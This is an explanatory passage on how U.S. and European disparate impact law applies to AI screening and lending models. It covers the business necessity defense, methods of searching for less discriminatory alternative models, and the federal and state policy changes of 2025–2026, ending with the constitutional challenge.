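Employers have an easier defense when the plaintiffs are older workers. The 1991 amendments changed Title VII but not the age discrimination law, which permits decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age." In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a Mississippi city gave larger percentage raises to police officers with less than five years' service, most of whom were under 40. The city wanted to match the pay at nearby departments. The Supreme Court accepted that reason and did not ask whether the city could have achieved its goal with less harm to older officers.

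In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), managers scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and added points for years of service. The company used the scores to choose whom to lay off, and 30 of the 31 people who lost their jobs in the disputed layoffs were at least 40.

The Supreme Court held that an employer defending a disparate-impact age claim must prove that the factors it used were reasonable, but not that they were a business necessity. This lighter standard governs the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

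European law is more demanding. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v. Weber von Hartz* (1986), a German department store had excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women, from its pension plan. The store wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoon and Saturday shifts. The European Court of Justice held that such a policy must serve a real business need, be suitable for meeting it, and be necessary for that purpose. This proportionality test makes the search for a less harmful method part of the employer's defense.

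### Is accurate prediction enough?

The Wonderlic's creators did not design it for a paper mill, so its scores might easily have had nothing to do with performance there. A trained model's developer, however, builds it to predict a particular target and will normally discard it if it fails. Barocas and Selbst see this as the central weakness of disparate impact law. Courts and the federal guidelines accept a practice as a business necessity if it predicts future employment outcomes, and the software is built to find such correlations, so the defense would succeed almost automatically.

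Pauline Kim rejects that conclusion in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). She agrees that the defense would be "entirely tautological" if any correlation could satisfy it, and infers that courts should not apply it that way. In her view, the employer has to justify the model and its target, not merely show that one predicts the other. Courts usually defer to employers about which skills a job needs, but she sees no reason for deference when software found the criteria and the employer never considered why they mattered. She also argues that Title VII's special protection for professionally developed ability tests does not cover most models, because they look for behavior that correlates with success rather than testing ability.

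Kim also makes a more ambitious textual argument. Title VII forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that tend to deprive people of opportunities because of race or sex, and she reads this as a direct ban on biased classification, separate from ordinary disparate impact doctrine. That reading is possible but risky, because the U.S. Code lets a plaintiff establish an unlawful practice "based on disparate impact" only through the stages of proof Congress wrote in 1991. A judge may well see her theory as a way around them.

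*Incomprehensible Discrimination* reaches a result similar to Kim's through an invented court opinion about a police department staffed by animals. The department hires with a model that predicts a fair and widely accepted index of performance. Carnivores average higher on the index, partly because of past discrimination. The model predicts 100 for Charles, a herbivore whose true index is 150, and 150 for Bert, a carnivore whose true index is 100. Its scores correlate with performance only because they reveal who is a carnivore. The imaginary judges rule that the department must show that the scores explain performance through some chain of cause and effect. Running speed would qualify because fast officers catch more suspects, but a favorite pop song, which the model also uses, probably would not.

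Employers have a good answer to part of this. All hiring depends on prediction, and an interviewer's hunch is no easier to explain than a model. Employers did not always rely on the theory behind older tests either. Albemarle's official chose the Wonderlic partly because he had used it before. The *Albemarle* standard requires prediction or correlation, not a causal explanation. Requiring an explanation could rule out useful models that work for reasons nobody has identified. Checking whether the scores predict performance within each group would catch the model that preferred Bert to Charles, and would burden the employer much less.

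But employers do have to defend the target. A hospital could have proved that the health program described earlier predicted medical costs accurately, but that would not have shown that the program found the sickest patients. Similarly, a correlation with supervisors' ratings helps an employer only if the ratings measure the work. The table applies each legal standard to the employer's evidence, assuming the employer has the 0.30 correlation but has never checked whether the ratings measure the work.

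| Standard | What has to be true of the practice | Is the evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *Albemarle* (1975) | It predicts important parts of the job | No, until the employer checks the ratings |
| *Dothard* (1977) | It is necessary to safe and efficient work | Almost certainly not |
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | It significantly serves a legitimate goal | Probably, since the plaintiff has to disprove it |
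| Title VII since 1991 | It is job related and consistent with business necessity | Probably not, though courts differ |
| US age law | It uses a reasonable factor other than age | Probably |
| European law | It is a suitable and necessary way to meet a real need | No |

The entry for current Title VII law is the most debatable. Congress told courts to apply the concepts that predate *Wards Cove*, and *Albemarle* is the fullest account of them in a case about statistical evidence. It would be odd if a company could avoid that ruling by automating the comparison the justices found inadequate.

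Even so, Barocas and Selbst's worry is justified for some models. The guidelines in *Albemarle* allowed employers to measure success by attendance or length of service if a careful job analysis showed that these were important. An employer with high turnover could therefore defend a model that predicts who will quit, even if it relies on commuting distance and disadvantages Black applicants in a segregated city. The target is legitimate and the predictions are accurate, possibly within each group as well. The plaintiffs would probably lose at this stage and have to propose an alternative.

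Employers who paste résumés into a general-purpose language model have a weaker defense. No one trained the model to predict performance in their jobs, so they can't assume that its output correlates with performance. Unless they run their own study, they have little more evidence than Duke Power had for its diploma rule.

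## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer that has checked its ratings and validated its model will probably win at the second stage, but it can still lose the case if the plaintiff shows that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity. Similarly, a plaintiff in a product liability case may have to show that a safer design was possible. This stage rarely decided disputes about written tests, but it matters more for trained models because a developer can often build a second model that is equally accurate and has a smaller disparity.

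### What the plaintiff has to show

In 1991, Congress told courts to follow the law on less discriminatory alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but that law was unclear. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) describes disagreements about who must find the alternative, how well it has to work and how much it may cost.

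The usual view is that the plaintiff must identify a less discriminatory alternative. The Supreme Court said so in passing in *Albemarle*, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted the same rule for housing in 2013. But some authority puts the burden on the defendant. Soon after *Griggs*, the Fourth Circuit held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that a practice was a business necessity only if no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial effect, and several other appeals courts agreed. Under the federal guidelines of 1978, employers were supposed to look for alternatives when they validated a test. As late as 2006, the Eighth Circuit required an employer to show that other measures could not have produced the same result.

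Some courts require the alternative to be "equally effective," while the EEOC suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" was enough. For lending models, *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three thresholds that recur in practice. A lender may accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of its current model, within the current model's margin of error, or better than the model it used before.

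These thresholds can lead to very different results. In the running example, the model's scores correlated at 0.30 with supervisors' ratings, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.44. Under the margin-of-error threshold, an alternative with a correlation of 0.20 would count as equal, although it would probably be worse at picking good workers. That threshold favors plaintiffs when the employer has tested its model on only a few people, which at least gives employers a reason to collect more data.

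An alternative can qualify even if it costs more. The court in *Lorillard* held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice, but courts have rejected expensive alternatives, especially when it was unclear that they would narrow the gap. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the credit discrimination law, went further in cases against the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let dealers mark up interest rates. The bureau listed three alternatives that would all have reduced the lenders' revenue.

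Under Title VII, an employer is liable on this ground only if it also "refuses to adopt" the alternative. It is hard to argue that an employer refused an alternative it didn't know about, so it is unclear whether a plaintiff who first proposes a better test at trial can win anything for people the old test has already excluded. The argument for refusal is stronger if a developer trained a fairer model, compared the two and chose the less fair one, and its records might prove that it did. If an employer licenses the software, only the vendor can retrain the model, but the employer could still refuse to change the cutoff or switch vendors.

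### Why the stage rarely decided cases about paper tests

A plaintiff challenging a written exam would have had to design another exam and show that it predicted performance about as well and would narrow the gap between groups. Courts do not accept speculative alternatives, and nobody could know how rejected applicants would have done on an exam they never took. Some cases also ended before courts considered alternatives. The Supreme Court had no need to consider them in Albemarle's case because the company had not shown that its tests were job related.

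Lenders have used statistical models for decades, but the search for a less discriminatory alternative has been neglected in lending too. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, report that courts rarely reach this stage in lending cases and that regulators typically settle before anyone has developed the standard. In a shorter account, Gillis and colleagues attribute this neglect to the lack of clear guidelines and standard search methods.

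Software removes some of these obstacles. Anyone with the application files can run the same 1,000 applicants through a second model and see who passes.

### Equal accuracy with a smaller gap

Suppose a developer builds an alternative to the screening model. It passes the same number of people, 264, and the same number of them could do the job.

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | z | Capable people who pass |
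|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 | 3.2 | About 238 |
| Alternative | 168 of 600 (28%) | 96 of 400 (24%) | 0.86 | 1.4 | About 238 |

The four-fifths rule and the two-standard-deviation test both flag the original model, and neither flags the alternative. Researchers call this situation model multiplicity, in which several models predict equally well but make different predictions about particular people. It is possible here because the original model makes so many mistakes, including turning away more than 560 people who could do the job. The alternative passes 12 fewer people from group A and 12 more from group B, and it loses no accuracy as long as the people added are as capable as those they replace. If a model made almost no mistakes, few such swaps would be possible without losing accuracy.

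Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested how much less discriminatory an alternative model can be in practice. They trained about four million models on three public datasets covering lending, employment and mortgages. The models in each comparison used the same training method and differed only by chance, for example in which records they learned from. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. All the computing together cost about $165.

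However, each experiment used only 3,000 records, including those set aside for testing, while a lender may have millions. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to be more alike, so retraining a large lender's model would probably achieve less.

### How developers search

Most searches follow the same steps.

1. The developer decides how accurate an alternative has to be.
2. The developer trains many candidate models.
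3. The developer measures each candidate's accuracy and gap on records it did not learn from.
4. Among the candidates that are accurate enough, the developer picks the one with the smallest gap and tests it again on fresh records.

The final test is necessary because the winner of a large contest is often partly lucky.

#### Varying features and settings

The simplest way to produce candidates is to remove one feature, retrain the model, then put it back and repeat with the next feature. Lenders call this drop-one analysis. It fails when two features carry the same information, like the district and the high school in an earlier example. Trying every combination would solve that problem, but 20 features have more than a million combinations.

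A developer can also vary technical settings or the type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to demonstrate a search both within one type of model and across types. Changing what the model predicts can help too, as it did in the health program that predicted costs. Black and colleagues cite models trained on U.S. tax data, where the disparity shrank without any new data when the models predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.

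#### Adding a fairness term

Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A developer can tell the software to minimize a combined score instead:

score = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ allows more error in order to shrink the gap. Adversarial debiasing replaces the gap with a second model that predicts each applicant's race or sex from the first model's output. The developer trains the first model to predict repayment well while revealing as little as possible about race or sex to the second. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* says that the company, an online lender, now uses this method.

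A fairness term directs the search toward smaller gaps instead of leaving them to chance. But the software usually works with approximations of the error and the gap that are easier to calculate. Gillis and colleagues warn that these approximations can make it seem that no good alternative exists when one does.

#### Exact optimization

Gillis and colleagues avoid the approximations by considering only linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Their program searches all possible weights for the model with the smallest disparity, under two conditions:

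new false negative rate ≤ old false negative rate

new false positive rate ≤ old false positive rate

In lending, a false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and a false positive is a borrower who defaults. The method limits both kinds of error because equally accurate models can earn different profits. Suppose a default costs the lender $1,000 and a repaid loan earns $100. The lender should approve only applicants with at least a 91 percent chance of repaying (1,000 ÷ 1,100). If a second model approves one more borrower who repays and one more who defaults than the first, it is equally accurate but earns $900 less.

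The program either produces a less discriminatory linear model or proves that none exists, a proof that trial and error cannot provide. The proof applies only to linear models and to the data the lender supplied, so a plaintiff could still propose another type of model.

#### Knowing when to stop

Lenders have complained that a search by trial and error could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose that a developer should stop when the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The developer does not know the expected reduction, but the researchers' algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on it that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

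In tests of the algorithm, each additional model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. The algorithm often trained tens of models more than a fully informed developer would have, and even more on the mortgage data. A developer could show the algorithm's calculation to a court as evidence of a reasonable search. The calculation would prove only that retraining in the same way is no longer worthwhile, since changing the prediction target or adding a feature might still help.

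### The case for a duty to search

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude that companies should have to look for alternatives before using a model with a disparate impact. They argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, so a court should ask what reasonable steps the company took to find one, not whether the plaintiff can produce one. They also argue that a company can hardly claim "necessity" for a model if it could have found an equally good and less harmful one with modest effort.

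Black and colleagues would change the second stage by requiring the defendant to show that it searched for less discriminatory alternatives, as well as validating the model. The defendant would need procedures for obtaining or estimating demographic data, measuring disparities before and after launch, looking for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt them. It would also have to record why it stopped looking. The plaintiff could still propose an overlooked alternative at the third stage. Black and colleagues would expect companies to spend more when the disparity is larger, and would not let a company object that it had already paid for the existing model.

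The practical argument is strong because developers already train and compare many models to improve accuracy, and recording the gap for each one adds little work. Plaintiffs are in a much worse position because, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains, straightforward search methods require either the contested model or much of its training data. Civil rights investigators have the same difficulty, and *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) calls for faster search methods and better theory about when an alternative is likely to exist.

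The legal argument for a duty to search is weaker. The 1991 amendments require the plaintiff to demonstrate the alternative, so a judge might conclude that the employer doesn't have to prove there is none. The 1978 guidelines support a duty to search more clearly, but the EEOC has proposed withdrawing them. When Black and colleagues published their article, no court had ruled on the question.

### Limits of the search

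*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the objections a company might raise. It finds some truth in each, but also a practical answer to most of them.

#### Alternatives that work only in hindsight

The most serious difficulty is that a plaintiff knows who applied, which the developer did not know when building the model. The plaintiff can therefore almost always find a model that would have produced a smaller gap among those applicants, but that model may do no better with future applicants.

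Suppose the two models disagree about 48 people in group B. The alternative passes 30 of them and the original passes the other 18, which accounts for the 12 extra people. If both models had the same underlying pass rate for group B, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11 percent of the time. The improvement might be real, but these applicants alone do not prove it.

Laufer and colleagues would accept an alternative only if it could reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate and have a significantly smaller gap. They favor projections from data available before launch for deciding whether a company did something wrong. For deciding what the company should do next, they say the most accurate projections also use data from after launch, but they worry that using this data could make the company liable for results it could not have foreseen. They don't resolve this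 tension, but a court could ease it by ordering the company to switch models without penalizing its original choice.

Accuracy is also uncertain because an employer never sees the work of people it rejected, so it cannot directly check whether the newcomers from group B would have done well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether any alternative is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. The test assumes that no such alternative exists until the data show otherwise, so it may miss one if the dataset is small. A company should not treat a failure to find an alternative as proof that none exists.

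#### Mathematical and computational limits

If members of one group are more often qualified, a perfectly accurate model must select them more often. A company might argue that this makes a trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates inevitable. Laufer and colleagues calculate when the trade-off begins. They define a model's utility as the share of qualified people it selects minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ is now the weight the company gives to selecting unqualified people. A decision rule with equal selection rates and no loss of utility exists if the original model's utility is no higher than:

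U* = 1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group that are qualified.

In the running example, suppose that 82 percent of group A and 77 percent of group B could do the job, which gives the 800 capable applicants assumed earlier. If λ is 1, U* is 1 − 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.96. The original model passes 30 percent of the capable applicants and 13 percent of the others, so its utility is only 0.17. The inevitable trade-off therefore does not excuse the model's gap. But the formula assumes perfect knowledge of who is qualified, so it does not show that a developer could train a model with no gap.

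Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding an alternative can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Each type of applicant a model accepts affects both its utility and the gap, and the search has to find a combination of types whose effects on the gap cancel out. They show that an efficient method with full information about the population can get arbitrarily close to the smallest possible gap. The difficulty therefore mostly disappears if the law ignores trivial improvements.

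#### Trying it on real data

Laufer and colleagues tested simple searches that retrained a model 100 times and kept the version with the smallest gap. On a large set of U.S. income data, every search reduced the gap on new records, by 4.5 percentage points for one kind of model, 1.7 for another, and 1.0 or less for the most accurate kind, whose utility slightly improved. On a much smaller German credit dataset with little initial gap, no reduction was statistically significant.

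Even the successful searches often discarded the model that later proved best. For the most accurate kind of model, the version with the smallest gap in testing also had the smallest gap on new records only 30 to 37 percent of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be reluctant to punish a company for rejecting a model that later looks better. But Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff use a rejected model as evidence that the company knew of an alternative and refused it. The two positions are compatible if the court looks at the test results the company had when it chose its model.

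#### Effects on the people the model serves

A smaller gap does not always help the disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender's model approves 180 of 600 people in group A and 84 of 400 in group B, and an alternative approves 120 and 72. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's rises from 0.70 to 0.90, but 12 fewer people in group B get loans. If fewer of the remaining borrowers default, the lender might earn just as much, so the alternative would satisfy a definition based only on business needs. Laufer and colleagues warn that such alternatives can leave consumers worse off, including members of the group the law is supposed to protect. A court can guard against this by also checking how many people in each group benefit.

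### Whether using race in the search is disparate treatment

A developer can't measure a racial gap without knowing or estimating people's race. Critics of race-aware searches can argue that a company choosing a model because of its racial results is making a decision because of race. In the running example, 12 fewer people from group A pass under the alternative, and the employer plainly couldn't legally remove 12 people from the list by hand because of their race. *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court limited an employer's power to discard test results because of their racial pattern, gives this objection some force.

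Black and colleagues answer that a developer who compares finished models makes no decision about any individual. The chosen model applies the same rule to everyone and does not use race as an input. They distinguish choosing a model this way from the admissions programs that the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, where race could decide whether a particular applicant got in. That case also concerned the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which does not apply directly to private companies.

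Their answer is persuasive for a comparison made before launch, when no applicant has yet passed or failed. It is less certain for a fairness term, because race then helps determine the model's weights. Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. Using a different cutoff for each race would carry even more legal risk.

Many lenders act as if even the comparison were dangerous. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and found that many lenders separate the people who build a model from those who test it for bias, and give demographic data only to the testers. At some companies the builders cannot see the test results either. One engineer said that the testers would just tell the builders to change a model, without giving them enough information to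 know how.

Another company lets builders use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs. A lawyer there explained that someone who ran it 150 times could gradually work out the demographic information. The concern is reasonable, since repeated testing can become an indirect way of training on race. But separating builders from demographic data also makes searches slower and less effective, and several interviewees had concluded that it no longer suited complex models.

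### What searches have achieved in lending

Most participants who described a search to Black, Bogen and colleagues said they mainly used drop-one analysis. A few described more thorough searches that produced thousands of candidate models and allowed a 1 or 2 percent loss in performance. Some lenders may never begin a search. One institution, for example, considered a model low risk if its predictions did not widen historical differences in default rates between groups, even though those differences might partly reflect past discrimination.

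Finding an alternative is often easier than getting the company to use it. Several participants said that business managers make the final decision and may accept the legal risk of keeping the original model. Modelers sometimes reject an alternative over a tiny loss of performance. Yet a vendor pointed out that the same companies may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. A company that tolerates that decline seems to have little reason to reject a fairer model over a similar loss.

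In the best-known search, Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its loan model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's features and varied its settings. It treated an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the original model's margin of error, and found several such alternatives that reduced the disparity.

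Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models." The two sides could not agree on how to decide whether two models perform equally well. The work had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. A plaintiff would have had less cooperation and might easily have run out of money before getting that far.

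Lenders told Black, Bogen and colleagues that they search mainly because government examiners expect it, not because they fear private lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review." That pressure has weakened. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that in April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit discrimination regulation. The companies and nonprofits suing to restore it include SolasAI, which sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models.

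## Where the test still applies and whether the Constitution allows it

Several federal agencies, including the CFPB, abandoned disparate impact in 2025 and 2026. An agency can withdraw its regulations and stop bringing cases, but it cannot repeal a statute, and Congress has not changed the five main ones. People who lose a job, a home or a loan can therefore still bring some disparate impact claims. The table shows where those claims stand at the end of 2026.

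| Law | Can the person harmed sue over an unequal effect? | Government enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | Yes | The EEOC has stopped investigating these claims |
| Age discrimination law (jobs) | Employees can; courts disagree about applicants | The EEOC has stopped here too |
| Fair Housing Act | Yes | HUD has proposed repealing its regulation |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Unsettled | The CFPB has removed the effects test |
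| Title VI (federally funded programs) | No | Three departments have dropped their rules, and HUD has proposed to |
| State civil rights laws | Yes in many states | State agencies and attorneys general |

### How the federal agencies withdrew

In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). He also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law that includes such liability.

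#### Federally funded programs

The order has had its greatest effect under Title VI because of *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama made English its official language in 1990 and then offered its driver's license exam only in English. Martha Sandoval sued under a Justice Department regulation that barred recipients of federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such a regulation. They can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.

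After that decision, the effects rule depended on the agencies, and they have been repealing it. The Justice Department withdrew its version on December 10, 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A school district might buy software that predicts which pupils will misbehave and flags Black pupils at an unjustifiably high rate. Without proof of intent, those pupils' parents cannot sue under Title VI, and the Education Department will no longer act for them.

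HUD (2026) proposed the same change to its own Title VI rules on August 10. It argues that a regulation cannot forbid what the statute permits, and that since *Loper Bright* agencies must follow the best reading of a statute. This is a good argument about Title VI, whose text contains no effects test, but it does not apply to Title VII, because Congress wrote an effects test into that statute.

#### Housing

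HUD's other proposal, from January 14, 2026, would repeal its disparate impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) explains that the repeal would leave courts to develop the standard. HUD has not declared disparate impact claims invalid, and it has no power to overrule *Inclusive Communities*.

The regulation has changed with several administrations. HUD adopted it in 2013, narrowed it in 2020, and restored it in 2023 after a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the narrower version. In August, HUD reopened the comment period on the January proposal to take views on its Title VI changes. Williams (2026), writing for a housing advocacy group, gives October 9 as the closing date. HUD had apparently issued no final rule by early December. If HUD finalizes the proposal, tenants will keep their claims but lose a regulation that sets out the order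 of proof more favorably to them than some courts do.

#### Jobs

The EEOC has gone further than rewriting rules and has decided to stop investigating disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, which reports that the agency considers intentional discrimination "more egregious." Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools with "inherent biases." Applicants must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but they can go to court once the agency closes the file.

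The 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the four-fifths rule, are close to repeal. Law360 reported in October 2026 that the EEOC had sent its withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency's published agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The federal government had already stopped following the guidelines in its own hiring, and the Office of Personnel Management removed them from its regulations during the summer.

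The EEOC has completed two related withdrawals. It ended its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action on July 6 (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers*, 2026) and revoked its advice on arrest and conviction records on October 29 (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*).

Losing the 1978 guidelines would affect employers more than courts. Judges can still use tests of statistical significance, and *Albemarle* remains a precedent on validation. But employers would have no official instructions for checking a model before using it.

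#### Credit

Borrowers have the least secure position of anyone who can still sue. The CFPB's new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Unless the companies and nonprofits suing over the rule get the disparate impact test restored, a borrower will have to persuade a judge that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, without relying on the regulation.

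The wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes disparate impact liability hard to support. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* points to phrases in other laws that describe a result, such as the housing act's ban on making a home "unavailable" because of race. The credit act forbids creditors to "discriminate" but has no comparable phrase. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) relies on this difference to conclude that the act covers only intentional discrimination. The FTC, which helps enforce the act, now says that its own past disparate impact cases exceeded its powers.

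Since *Loper Bright*, judges owe the CFPB's new interpretation no more deference than its old one. The Fair Housing Act is also available to mortgage applicants, but usually not to people whom a model rejects for a car loan or a credit card.

### State law

Many states have their own civil rights statutes, some of which cover more employers than Title VII does. Illinois amended its statute to bar employers, starting in January 2026, from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring and other job decisions. The amendment also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for such a group, so it would apply to the company whose model ranked northern applicants above southern ones. California has had regulations on automated hiring decisions since October 2025, and New Jersey adopted general disparate impact rules in December 2025.

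State officials are also trying to fill the gap left by federal agencies. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, jobs, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026). Guidance cannot create new liability, and most states did not join. But a company that sells the same software nationwide has to consider the strictest state where its customers operate.

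By contrast, under the Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that a company meant to discriminate.

The constitutional objection also applies to state disparate impact laws, because the equal protection clause binds the states. Watson (2026) argues in *The Coming Collision* that California's law is vulnerable to this objection.

### Colorado's duty of care

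In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination." The definition covered unlawful differential impact as well as differential treatment. The duty applied to AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and health care.

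The law's standard was closer to negligence than to disparate impact. A company that ran a risk management program and assessed its system's effects each year would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, even if the system turned out to have an unjustified disparity. People harmed by a system could not have sued under the law, because only the attorney general could enforce it. But it covered developers directly, so nobody would have had to argue that a vendor was the employer's agent.

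Governor Jared Polis signed the bill reluctantly. He objected that it regulated results regardless of intent, while discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct. He overlooked half a century of disparate impact law, which shows how unfamiliar the idea remains even to officials who enact civil rights laws. Lawmakers postponed the start date from February to June 2026.

In April 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law, arguing mainly that it violated free speech by forcing the company to change its models' output. The Justice Department joined the suit with an equal protection claim. It argued that the law would push companies to adjust results by race, and attacked an exemption for software used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The exemption was easier to challenge because a state that bans unequal treatment but allows it for favored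 purposes is itself making a racial distinction, which is not true of a state that applies one effects test to everyone.

No court decided whether the duty was lawful. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a law based on disclosure, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when software materially influences an important decision, explain unfavorable results, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review.

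The new law does not make a company liable for an unequal effect. It may still help people who sue under other laws, because a rejected applicant often doesn't know that software was involved. An applicant who received a notice would learn that there is a practice to challenge, but not the pass rates of other applicants.

### *Ricci* and the warning in Scalia's concurrence

The constitutional argument against disparate impact begins with a dispute over firefighter promotions in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003, the city gave written exams to choose new lieutenants and captains. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Eighteen firefighters who had passed,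 17 of them white and one Hispanic, then sued for disparate treatment.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. The city had discarded the exam results because of the race of the people who did well. Under Title VII, it could do that only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was large enough for a prima facie case, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative. The majority found it had neither.

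Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that an employer may still consider, before anyone takes a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. That reasoning supports a developer who compares several models before launch, but it counts against an employer who runs 1,000 applications through a model, dislikes the racial result and switches models before sending out invitations.

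The Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII and left open whether disparate impact law is constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wrote separately that this only postponed "the evil day" when the justices would have to answer that question. In his view, the law puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to look at the racial results of their policies and base decisions on them. He reasoned that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not make private employers do so either.

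Scalia also suggested that the law might survive if courts treated disparate impact as evidence that helps "smoke out" intentional discrimination. But he doubted that the statute works this way, because an employer cannot escape liability by proving that it acted in good faith.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's argument

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked in February 2026 whether the agency's interpretation of Title VII was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 that the interpretation was unconstitutional, in a five-step argument that builds on Scalia's concurrence.

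1. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group.
2. An employer who could be liable for the impact alone has a reason to change its practices until the racial results look acceptable.
3. Changing even a neutral practice in order to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against people in the group that loses by the change.
4. The government may not pressure private employers to discriminate by race unless it can meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly designed rule.
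5. Courts should avoid this conflict by reading Title VII to cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which goes beyond what the Supreme Court has held. *Ricci* concerned a city that discarded results people had already earned. For the wider claim about neutral practices, the office cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy. A dissent is not law, and the refusal left the school's victory in place. In *Inclusive Communities*, Kennedy wrote that a housing authority's awareness of race does not by itself make a race-neutral policy unlawful.

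The third step also conflicts with a part of the statute that the office says it is preserving. In the earlier example, two screening models find the same number of capable people, but one has a smaller gap. An employer that refuses to switch to that model can be liable under the rule on less discriminatory alternatives. If it switches because of the smaller gap, 12 fewer people in group A pass, and on the office's reasoning those people might claim intentional discrimination. The office treats refusal as a sign of bad intent, but it does not explain how an employer could comply with the statute without risking such a claim.

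#### The voting rights decisions

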